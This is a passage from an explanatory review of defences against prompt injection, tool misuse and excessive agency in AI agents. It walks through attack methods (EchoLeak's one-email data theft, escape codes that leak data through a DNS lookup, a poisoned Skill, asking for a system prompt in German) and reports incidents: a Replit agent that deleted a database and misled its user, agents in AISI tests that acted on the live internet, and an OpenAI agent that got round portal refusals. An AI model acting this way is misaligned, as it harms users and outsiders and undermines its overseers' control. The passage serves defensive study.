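OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the idea to several levels of authority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. For indirect injection, they used another model to plant instructions in search results and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if those instructions weren't there. The largest improvement in robustness, 63%, was on a different attack, in which users try to extract the system message. On types of attack left out of training, including injections through other tools, the largest gain was 34%. The researchers expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

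In March 2026, OpenAI published a stronger version, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that could try a message, see whether it worked and revise it. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so they still succeeded in 11.8% of cases. General ability fell only slightly.

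Guo and colleagues also state the ranking rule exactly, which reveals a gap. The rule starts with the set of all possible responses and works down from the system message to the tool results. At each level *i*, it keeps the responses that satisfy that level's instructions, *C*ᵢ, unless none would remain:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if this leaves at least one response; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

Injections often add to a task without contradicting it. Suppose the IT department forbids payments without a contract, an employee asks the assistant to pay the printer, and the printer's invoice contains an instruction to forward her other invoices to a stranger. The assistant can follow all three instructions, so the hierarchy rule, read literally, requires it to forward the invoices. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) therefore treats hierarchy, which settles conflicts between instructions, as related to, but distinct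 from, separating instructions from data.

An operator can fill this gap with a standing instruction not to act on requests found in email. Wallace and colleagues instead trained a model to treat every instruction in a web page or tool result as illegitimate. That blocks the stranger's request, but it also blocks the legitimate case Chang and colleagues describe, in which a user asks the agent to do what a document says.

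### Building the distinction into the model

An ordinary language model converts a given token into the same list of numbers, called its embedding, no matter who wrote it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. It makes the data embedding by taking the numbers in the instruction embedding in pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). An attacker can't undo the rotation by writing text, because the software around the model decides which tokens to rotate.

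ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with models that had only markers and a prompt, without any training against attacks. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injections, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the injected text the embeddings for instructions instead. The models then followed it almost twice as often.

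A model can have information about which tokens are instructions and which are data, and still often follow injected instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of token apart with 100% accuracy from the first layer onwards. Yet on the second of those benchmarks, the attack success rate only fell from 43.3% to 41.3%.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) acts on a later stage of the calculation, in the model's attention heads, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the current step. It adds a gate to each head that multiplies the weight of untrusted tokens by a learned number between 0 and 1. If a trusted and an untrusted token start with equal weight and the gate is 0.1, the trusted token gets 1/1.1, or about 91%, of their combined attention. The gates can thus remove most of the invoice's influence on heads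 that help the model follow instructions, while other heads still process it.

The October 2026 paper compares this defence with an improved version of SecAlign, using fixed attacks and attacks written by a language model that had practised against particular targets. The table gives the highest attack success rate found in each case.

| Model and type of attack | No defence | SecAlign++ | Heads of Security |
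|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, practised | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, practised | 99% | 82% | 1% |

In the first two rows, an undefended model blocked every fixed attack but failed almost every time against an attacker that had been able to practise. Every low figure above that comes from fixed attacks may therefore understate how often such an attacker would succeed.

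Gating is a large improvement, but the measured rates of 10% and 1% may be too low. The attacker that practised against the gated GPT-OSS model succeeded only 3.2% of the time during training, so it had little to learn from. Attackers with full access to the models reached 50% success even against the gated version, although they needed about three times as much computation as against the other two versions.

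The new defence also did less damage to the models' ordinary abilities. On school maths problems with one worked example in the prompt, SecAlign++ cut Llama's score from 93.7% to 2.0%, while the gated version scored 93.2%. ASIDE had trouble with tools and completed only 10% of the tasks on a standard agent benchmark. The new defence's developers ran these comparisons and published them this month, so other groups have had little time to test it.

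### Is it impossible or only unsolved?

These results are evidence that separation is impossible, but they can't prove it, as Zverev and colleagues say of their own experiments. Two papers from 2026 offer proofs.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) is about wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. It proves that a wrapper can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. If someone gradually alters a safe prompt until it becomes dangerous, the wrapper has to leave every safe version unchanged. It can't change its behaviour abruptly, so it also leaves the version exactly on the borderline unchanged. The theorem is sound, but its scope is narrow. It doesn't cover filters that reject some prompts outright, because they do change abruptly, or retraining the model, which isn't a wrapper.

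Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a broader claim. They argue that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that processes trusted and untrusted text together without an enforced separation. Their argument begins with a standard formula for the smallest possible error when guessing whether a piece of text came from a trusted source:

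error = ½ (1 − *TV*)

*TV* measures how much the model's internal representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. At 0.9, even the best possible method of guessing from these representations whether text is trusted is wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text affects the parts of the model that choose actions, and that training can cover only finitely many of the endless ways to phrase an attack. They conclude that the model must fail on some attacks.

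This argument doesn't establish the claim. The overlap is obvious for single words such as "the", which occur in both data and instructions, but the paper only assumes that it persists once the model has processed a word in context. The last step also treats a lack of proof as failure. Finite training can't prove that a model will treat an unseen phrasing correctly, but the model may still do so.

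The property in the theorem requires a model to make the same decisions about actions however the same content is encoded, which is different from resisting injection. An agent that obeyed every injection in every encoding would satisfy it. Pant and colleagues also exempt ASIDE because they say it provides the separation their theorem calls for, even though 41.3% of attacks on one benchmark still succeeded against the Llama model with ASIDE. Whether the theorem covers a model therefore doesn't determine whether that model is safe.

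It is likely, but not proven, that language models will never fully separate data from instructions, and it is likelier for some systems than for others. Chen and colleagues mention Jatmo, a defence that trains a separate model for each task and brings attack success below 1%. Each model does only one task, so an attacker has no other task to redirect it to. A general office assistant has to accept new tasks in ordinary language, choose its next step from what it reads, and sometimes follow instructions in a document because the user asked it to. It could not do this if outside text never influenced its actions. Perhaps someone will design a model that allows only the right kinds of influence and guarantees that the wrong kinds can't occur, but none of the defences described here does so.

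David C's cautious conclusion is enough to guide anyone building an agent now. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can sometimes manipulate into misusing its authority, and using ordinary software to limit the damage. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and suggests that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

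## Tool misuse: permitted actions that serve an attacker

David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" adapts a term from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. In the story, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, destroyed valuable records without exceeding its permissions. An AI agent can do harm in the same way.

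### The compiler and the billing file

A compiler translates code into a form that a computer can run. Tymshare's compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file for optional debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write in that directory.

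SYSX also contained the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Each permission check correctly passed. The customer was allowed to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. But the operating system checked only the program making the request, so nothing checked whether the customer was allowed to write to the file he had named.

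Hardy considers the obvious patches and rejects them. The compiler could block all output to other directories, but customers had good reasons to put their output there. It could block only debugging output to SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access might want it there. It could reject the name of the billing file, but SYSX had other sensitive files, and developers would have to revise the compiler whenever they added one. The code had been correct until Tymshare added the licence.

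Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the customer's authority, and a request for the billing file would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the changes spread through the system.

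He preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not direct the compiler to it.

### Why an agent is harder to repair

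The office assistant searches files and pays invoices on the employee's authority. The printer supplier has no right to do either. If a line in the supplier's email makes the assistant search for a confidential contract, the file server accepts the request because it comes from the employee's own assistant, just as Tymshare's operating system accepted the compiler's request.

Hardy's repair works because the programmers know which authority each part of the compiler should use. The part that writes statistics needs the licence, and the part that writes debugging output needs the customer's permission. An agent's developers can't divide a language model this way. A payment call depends on everything in the context window, so it has no single author whose authority the software could check.

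This is why David C argues that engineers can fix a confused deputy flaw in classical software but not in a language model. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This resembles Tymshare's switch between authorities, except that the software around the model would do the switching. The rule suits an assistant that summarizes mail from strangers. Applied strictly, however, it would stop the assistant from paying any invoice it had read, because a printer has no right to take money from its customer's account. To pay an invoice, the assistant needs both the printer's information and the employee's authority.

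Similarly, capabilities can prevent a confused agent from reaching resources it has no permission to use, but they can't ensure that it properly uses the ones it can reach.

### What counts as tool misuse

Tool misuse occurs when an agent uses a permitted tool for a purpose that the user and operator did not authorise. OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, includes it in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises that entry as misuse of legitimate tools "through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions, or manipulated tool outputs". An honest employee can give an ambiguous instruction, so tool misuse doesn't always involve an attacker. For example, she might ask the assistant to pay "the September invoice", and it might pay the wrong supplier.

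Indirect prompt injection can cause tool misuse, but either can occur without the other. An injected instruction might make the assistant leave a late fee out of a summary, which misuses no tool. A fake invoice can lead the assistant to make a fraudulent payment even if the invoice contains no instructions.

Tool misuse differs from credential theft. A thief with the employee's password can log in and make a payment herself, but the company can stop her by changing the password or requiring a second proof of identity. In tool misuse, the thief never has the password. The company's assistant makes the payment, and the bank identifies it correctly. Changing the password doesn't help because the company has to give the assistant the new one. OWASP lists identity and privilege abuse separately from tool misuse, but Microsoft's summary of identity and privilege abuse includes exploiting "delegated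 trust", so a confused deputy could reasonably go under either heading.

Tool misuse also differs from a software flaw in the tool because the tool does exactly what the call specifies. If the payment tool misplaced a decimal point and paid 90,000 euros instead of 900, it would have a flaw that a developer could patch. Microsoft observes that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

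### Wrong tools, wrong details and harmful sequences

The simplest form of tool misuse is a call to the wrong tool. For example, an injection might make the assistant pay an invoice that the employee only wanted summarized. Software could prevent this by disabling the payment tool during summaries.

If the employee does ask the assistant to pay, the payment tool has to stay enabled. An injected instruction could then make the assistant send the right amount to a thief's account. The assistant would be using the right tool with an altered argument (a detail passed to a tool, such as an amount or a recipient). To catch this, software has to compare the account number with one the company obtained from a reliable source.

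A defence can miss such changes. Chang and colleagues also tested their 40 rewritten AgentDojo attacks, which altered only content, against MELON, a defence that runs the agent again with the user's task masked and compares the two runs. Eight attacks succeeded, compared with seven without a defence. The difference is too small to show that MELON made the agent less secure, but there is no sign that it helped. The attacks also waited for a condition that might not be met in the masked run, which may partly explain why MELON missed them.

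In other cases, the harm comes from a sequence of calls that each look routine. Suppose the printer asks when the company needs its next delivery, and the employee tells the assistant to reply. An injected instruction makes the assistant look up quotes from rival printers and include their prices in the reply. Employees search for quotes every day, and the employee did ask for a reply to this printer. But the two calls together reveal the rivals' prices. To catch this, a check on the second call would need a record that some of the reply's text came from confidential files.

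Chang and colleagues describe a similar sequence in Devin, a programming agent. Instructions on web pages led it to start a local web server that exposed its files, then make the server accessible from the internet and reveal the server's address. Programmers have legitimate reasons to start and share local servers, but this one was dangerous because of which files it exposed and who could reach it.

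### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents, internal websites and chat history. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal information from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Its researchers called the attack EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how it worked.

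"Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to click on anything in the email. She only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question later. The email covered many common office subjects, which made Copilot's search more likely to retrieve it. Its instructions led the model to select sensitive information from the context window and include it in the web address of an image. When Copilot displayed its answer, the employee's browser automatically requested the image, and the request contained the information.

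Microsoft had put safeguards at several points along this route. Each step also had an ordinary use, so Microsoft couldn't simply forbid it.

| What happened | Ordinary use | Why the safeguard failed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieved an outsider's email alongside internal documents. | Employees ask questions about their mail. | A classifier screened for injections, but the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient. |
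| The model put an image with an outside address in its answer. | Answers can contain links and images. | A filter removed outside addresses but missed one way of writing them. |
| The browser requested the image. | Web pages load images automatically. | A policy allowed images only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams service. |
| The Teams service contacted the attacker's server. | Online services often fetch content from other sites. | The browser's policy did not control where Teams sent its own requests. |

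The Teams service was arguably a second confused deputy. The approved list included Teams but not the attacker's server, and Teams would fetch an address for anyone who requested it. The researchers had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Unlike the language model, both services are ordinary software, and developers can restrict which addresses they fetch.

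Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, similar to the permission Tymshare gave its compiler. He proposes the term "LLM Scope Violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that an email from outside the organization "should not be able to relate to privileged data". Taken literally, that would block a lot of useful work. An employee who asks whether a supplier's quote fits her budget wants Copilot to relate an outside email to an internal document. In EchoLeak, the more serious failure was that internal data left the company.

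In a one-sentence public description, Microsoft states that "Ai command injection" in Copilot let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the official vulnerability record. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both ratings assume that the attack is easy and needs no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's is higher because it also counts effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small effect on data integrity.

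The record classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralize "special elements", which puts it in the same broad family as SQL injection. That classification fits the missed link format fairly well but is a poor match for the email's instructions, which were ordinary sentences with no special characters for software to remove.

Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, about four months after the report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The vulnerability became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild and customers didn't need to do anything. Neither the vulnerability record nor Ravia's article specifies which step Microsoft changed, so the patch may have closed the Teams route without making the model harder to manipulate.

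Aim's two accounts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the company's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the company's summary page, says organizations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting worked as described, it would have blocked this attack, but it would also have kept Copilot from answering questions about mail from customers or suppliers.

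Gruss, of Aim, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft's safeguards failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big", and that a lasting solution would require a fundamental redesign of agents. This explains the classifier's failure well, but not the failures of the link filter, which didn't cover the whole link format, or the approved list, which included services that forwarded requests. Developers could have found the last two problems without knowing anything about language models. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe that existing safeguards are inadequate.

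Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack of its kind on a widely used AI product, but Willison (2025), in a post about Ravia's article, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both claims can be true because attackers had hidden stolen data in links before, but the victim usually had to click on something or direct the chatbot to a malicious page.

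### A leak without a tool call

In EchoLeak, the browser sent the data when it displayed the answer, so the model didn't need a tool for sending messages. A case on Apple's macOS shows that even a plain text window can send data when it displays text.

Programmers often work in a terminal, a window where they type commands and read text output. Terminals recognise escape codes, which are sequences of characters that do things like change the text colour or move the cursor. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, warns that an injection can make a language model output these codes. In some terminals, the codes can also create links or write to the user's clipboard. In the macOS Terminal, they could trigger a DNS request.

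DNS translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. A lookup normally reaches a server run by the name's owner. If an attacker owns example.com, a lookup of "secret.example.com" can therefore deliver the word "secret" to her, even if nobody visits the site.

Chang and colleagues describe how Rehberger used this feature in an attack published in July 2026. A user asked an AI application in the terminal about one customer in a spreadsheet. One cell contained an instruction that made the model take information from other rows and encode it in an escape code. The model only produced text, but the terminal interpreted the code and sent the information out in a DNS request.

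The model didn't use a tool to send anything, so a log of its tool calls would not have shown the leak, and by a strict definition this isn't tool misuse. A threat model should still include it and treat displaying the model's output as an action with possible consequences.

Ordinary software can close this route reliably. Embrace The Red recommends converting escape codes into visible characters before they reach the terminal, so the user sees a few odd symbols and the terminal doesn't execute the codes. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, now gives developers similar advice about output from language models. Like a parameterized query, this protection doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, because it applies to every escape code the model produces.

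### The lethal trifecta

Five days after EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that makes such thefts possible:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

EchoLeak had all three, as did the GitHub attack by Invariant Labs. The Terminal case did too, but someone who reviewed only the application's tools could have concluded that it could not communicate externally.

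An attacker needs all three elements to steal private data through an injection, so completely removing any one of them should prevent the theft, but doing so is difficult.

Private data includes more than confidential files. Aim Labs says EchoLeak could have exposed anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history and the names of the user and her organization. An agent that only searches the public web still has the user's questions, which might reveal that her company plans to buy a competitor.

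Untrusted content is also hard to exclude, because a source that people trust can contain an attacker's text. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Claude that used a Skill, a set of instructions that users can install. The attacker took a legitimate Skill about security practices and added invisible text directing Claude to run a command. A user who installed it would have trusted it. The office assistant faces the same problem if a thief takes over a colleague's email account. Blocking all outside mail would also stop the assistant from processing suppliers' invoices.

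To remove external communication completely, developers have to examine every tool, every service that fetches content, and every program that displays the model's output. Taking away the email tool is not enough, since EchoLeak used an image and the Terminal attack used a DNS request. A payment can also carry information. One of the AgentDojo attacks that Chang and colleagues discuss tries to make a banking agent include the name of the user's music streaming service in a transfer to the attacker.

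Even complete removal protects only against data theft. The trifecta doesn't cover attacks that delete files or steal money, which may need only untrusted content and a tool that can do the damage. Suppose the company limited the office assistant to reading and paying invoices, and it couldn't open other files or send mail. It would have very little private data to leak, but a malicious invoice could still cause it to pay an attacker.

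## Excessive agency: more power than the task needs

A malicious email can only make the office assistant do what it can already do, so the damage depends on how much power the company has given it. Companies often give an agent more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, which is called excessive agency.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The idea of excess comes from the three root causes that OWASP lists: excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Without them, the definition would cover any agent that can do harm, including one that needs all its powers. In 2026 OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth to third place among its ten main risks for language-model applications,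 according to the security company ReversingLabs.

### Functions, permissions and autonomy

An agent has excessive functionality if its tools can do things its job never involves. Suppose the office assistant only needs to read and send mail, but the IT department connects it to the mailbox with a ready-made tool that can also delete messages. The model can then call the delete function too. OWASP also warns about tools that developers try out, replace and forget to disconnect, and about open-ended tools. For example, a developer who wants an agent to write files might let it run any command on the computer, when a tool that only writes files would do.

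A tool has excessive permissions when other systems allow it to do more than its task requires. The assistant needs to search only the files that the employee is allowed to open. If the search tool logs in with an administrator's account, it can also return the payroll and her colleagues' private documents.

Excessive autonomy means the agent can complete a high-impact action without anyone checking it first. The assistant would have too much autonomy if it could pay any amount to an account the company had never used, without asking the employee.

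Each of these has its own remedy. OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant that only has to summarize incoming mail, but whose mail tool can also send it. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The developer could have chosen a tool that only reads mail, logged in with read-only access, or required the user to press "send" on every message. Either of the first two would have stopped the theft, but the third depends on the user noticing something wrong.

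The office assistant is harder to restrict because sending mail is part of its job. The company can't remove that function, so it has to set narrower limits, such as a list of approved recipients, or require the employee's confirmation.

### One email, five sets of powers

Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to collect confidential documents, send them to her and pay her 5,000 euros. Suppose also that the model always obeys as far as its tools permit, and that the company has closed hidden routes for leaking data, such as the image request in EchoLeak. The email and the model are the same in every row of the table, but each row gives the assistant one more power than the row above.

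| What the assistant can do | Worst result |
|---|---|
| Read the email and summarize it | The employee gets a misleading summary. |
| Search the employee's files and draft replies | A draft contains confidential documents, which leak if she sends it. |
| Send mail to anyone | The stranger receives the employee's documents. |
| Search every employee's files | The stranger receives documents from the whole company. |
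| Pay invoices without confirmation | The company also loses 5,000 euros. |

The model is equally likely to follow injected instructions in every row, so a test that measured only how often it follows them would give all five assistants the same score.

A rough calculation shows how much the limits can matter. The expected loss from one malicious email is the probability that it works multiplied by the damage it can do:

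expected loss = *p* × *D*

As an invented example, if *p* is 10% and the assistant can pay out up to 50,000 euros, the expected loss is 5,000 euros. A better model that falls for only 1% of such emails reduces this to 500 euros. Keeping the old model but capping unconfirmed payments at 500 euros reduces it to 50 euros. The company can also set the cap exactly, whereas *p* depends on how hard attackers try. The cap has to apply to the daily total as well as to each payment, or an attacker could take the money in small amounts.

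Some of these powers are necessary. If the company uses the assistant to pay invoices, the assistant has to be able to make payments, so some risk will remain even after the company removes every power the job doesn't need.

### A condition that needs no attacker

Excessive agency begins when someone connects a tool the assistant doesn't need, and it may last for years without causing harm. For example, an assistant with unnecessary access to the payroll may never open it. An auditor can find excessive agency without running the model, by comparing the assistant's tools and accounts with its job. Tool misuse happens when an agent makes a particular call, and it can occur without excessive agency, since an assistant with only the powers it needs can still pay a fraudulent invoice.

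Excessive agency can also cause damage without injection. OWASP lists badly written but benign prompts and poorly performing models as other triggers. For example, the employee might ask the assistant to tidy her inbox, and it might delete the only copy of a supplier's contract by mistake, using a delete function it didn't need.

Excessive agency is also different from a model pursuing its own aims. OWASP's separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), has an entry for "rogue agents", which it associates with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. That entry concerns why a model acts as it does. A model with hidden aims could do little harm if it could only summarize mail, but even a well-behaved model could do a great deal by accident if it had an administrator's account. The two problems often appear together,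 and it can be hard to tell how much each contributed.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a production database, which holds the data that a live application uses. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's guide, says this happened during an explicit code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. It adds that the agent then misled its user about whether the data could be recovered.

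Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the case under rogue agents. The misleading answer partly supports that label, but explaining the deletion doesn't require any theory about the agent's motives. The freeze was a rule expressed in words, and the agent evidently could still delete the database. If software had removed that ability during the freeze, the same command would have produced an error, and the agent could have continued programming on a test copy.

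### AISI's internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July 2026. It gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

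Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining nine runs were therefore among the 43 with Mythos 5, a rate of about 21%. This rate is a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and mistakes in some task prompts made the exercise look impossible within its rules. Some agents also reused material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs weren't independent. OpenAI also says the conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment.

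AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The same access let them contact strangers without breaking out of their test environment. The task needed only a much narrower connection. AISI is now building finer network controls into these exercises and will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI is still unsure when they understood that their actions were real. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe. The model's conduct and the open connection can both be blamed. Better training might have prevented the behaviour, and limiting the connection to approved download sites would have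 blocked most contact with outsiders, whatever the model was trying to do.

AISI also mentions that it never specifically told the agents to avoid such uses of the internet. An instruction might have helped, but the Replit case suggests it would have been a weak substitute for a technical limit.

### The Medicare portal

The third case involved an agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, it opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said the portal had refused some of the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the refusals.

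The consequences seem to have been limited. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI acknowledges in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that its models "took actions we did not intend". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, in a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

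This case fits the three root causes less well. Nobody had given the agent permission to open those files, so removing a permission from its account would not have helped. Its task required it to request pages from websites, and a capable agent can use the same kind of request to look for weaknesses. An auditor reviewing the agent's powers might have considered "web access" quite modest.

How much power a tool provides therefore depends partly on the model using it. AISI admits to a related mistake. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, but didn't reconsider quickly enough as newer ones became more capable. An operator who replaces the model behind an agent should review the agent's tools again, even if they haven't changed.

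### From least privilege to least agency

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the permissions it needs. OWASP extends this rule to agents under the name "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

Suppose two office assistants use the same bank login. One pays each invoice as soon as it reads it. The other prepares the payments, and an employee releases them each afternoon. The login gives both the same permissions, but only the first can empty the account overnight. Besides permissions, least agency covers how many steps an agent can take by itself, how long it keeps each power, and which actions must wait for a person.

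Some of these limits are simple to set. ReversingLabs quotes Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, who recommends limiting the number of steps and tool calls in each session. It also quotes Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, who wants agents to have credentials that give access only to what they need, expire quickly and are easy to revoke.

Least agency may not be a new principle. Letting an agent make payments without confirmation arguably gives it a privilege, so least privilege, interpreted broadly, already covers this case. The new name is still useful because someone can check every account an agent uses and forget to ask which decisions the agent may make without approval.

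Working out the minimum is the difficult part. An assistant with a varied job needs many powers over a week, but most requests need only a few of them. The company could enable the payment tool only when the employee asks for a payment, and decide this before the assistant reads any outside mail. That works for "summarize this email" but badly for "deal with this morning's mail", which might require a search, three replies and a payment.

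### Whether useful agents need broad powers

People buy agents to handle requests like that one, so limiting their powers makes them less useful. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, argues in ReversingLabs' article that agents need enough freedom to find and repair their own security gaps, and that restricting them makes them both less capable and less secure. He also says nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates new behaviour each time. He would rather detect failures quickly, find their cause and let the system adapt.

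An operator can limit an agent's effects without predicting its behaviour, though he is right that nobody can list everything it might do. As Hayes argues, permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. For example, a bank can reject every payment above 500 euros without knowing why the assistant attempted it.

Fast feedback is valuable for mistakes that people can undo, but it helps less with a leaked document or a payment to a thief. Recent incidents also give little reason to expect feedback to be fast. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. OWASP similarly advises that monitoring can limit the damage from excessive agency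 but doesn't prevent it.

The objection is stronger for powers that an agent needs only occasionally. If the company blocks the assistant from paying new suppliers, an employee will have to make those payments, but if it allows them, it may lose money to a convincing fake invoice. The usual compromise is to let the assistant prepare the payment and have a person approve it.

### Whether people read what they approve

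Approval only works if the person reads the request. Approval fatigue is the tendency to click "yes" without reading after many routine requests.

There are signs that this happens with agents. Invariant Labs says many Claude Desktop users stop checking tool calls, although it gives no count. Careful readers can also make the wrong decision. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe agents whose "confident, polished explanations" misled people into approving harmful actions, a problem serious enough to have its own entry in OWASP's list for agents.

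AISI's incident is some evidence for human review. One agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and pressed the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer was better placed than most users of agents, because checking strangers' code is a normal part of running such a project. An employee approving her own assistant's requests has less reason to be suspicious and may be busy with something else.

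None of these reports measures how often people approve requests without reading them, so they can't show how much protection a confirmation step provides. They do suggest that counting every approval as a careful decision would be unwise.

Designers can control how often the assistant asks for confirmation. Suppose it asks 50 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The employee will see one harmful request in 200 working days, after thousands that she was right to approve. If the assistant asks only about payments to new accounts, perhaps twice a week, she will see about 80 requests in the same period. If the harmful request is one of these payments, it is now one in 80. OWASP and Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* both recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which is more realistic than asking about everything.

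If the model writes the explanation in the request, an injection can influence what the employee reads. It is safer for ordinary software to take the amount and account number directly from the tool call and show whether the company has paid that account before. For a new account, the employee should also call the supplier on a phone number that she didn't get from the invoice.

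## Attacks that unfold across turns, memory and several agents

The developers of a web shop decide in advance what each field of its order form may contain. The office assistant accepts whatever its users write, and they can attach a photo, switch to Polish, or refer to something they said last week. An attacker has the same freedom and doesn't have to fit her attack into one email. She can split it across several documents, have it take effect only when a user makes a particular request, or get the assistant to save it in memory for later.

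### Why nobody can test every conversation

The meaning of a message often depends on earlier turns. An employee who types "yes" may be approving a payment or saying that a summary was helpful, and a filter that checks only that word can't distinguish the two.

Changing the language or file format of a request can also get around an assistant's restrictions. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Johann Rehberger writes that Microsoft had tried to stop its Copilot assistant from revealing its system message, but Copilot printed the message when he asked for it in German. Microsoft later blocked this. Copilot also refused to list its tools until he asked for the list in a different file format.

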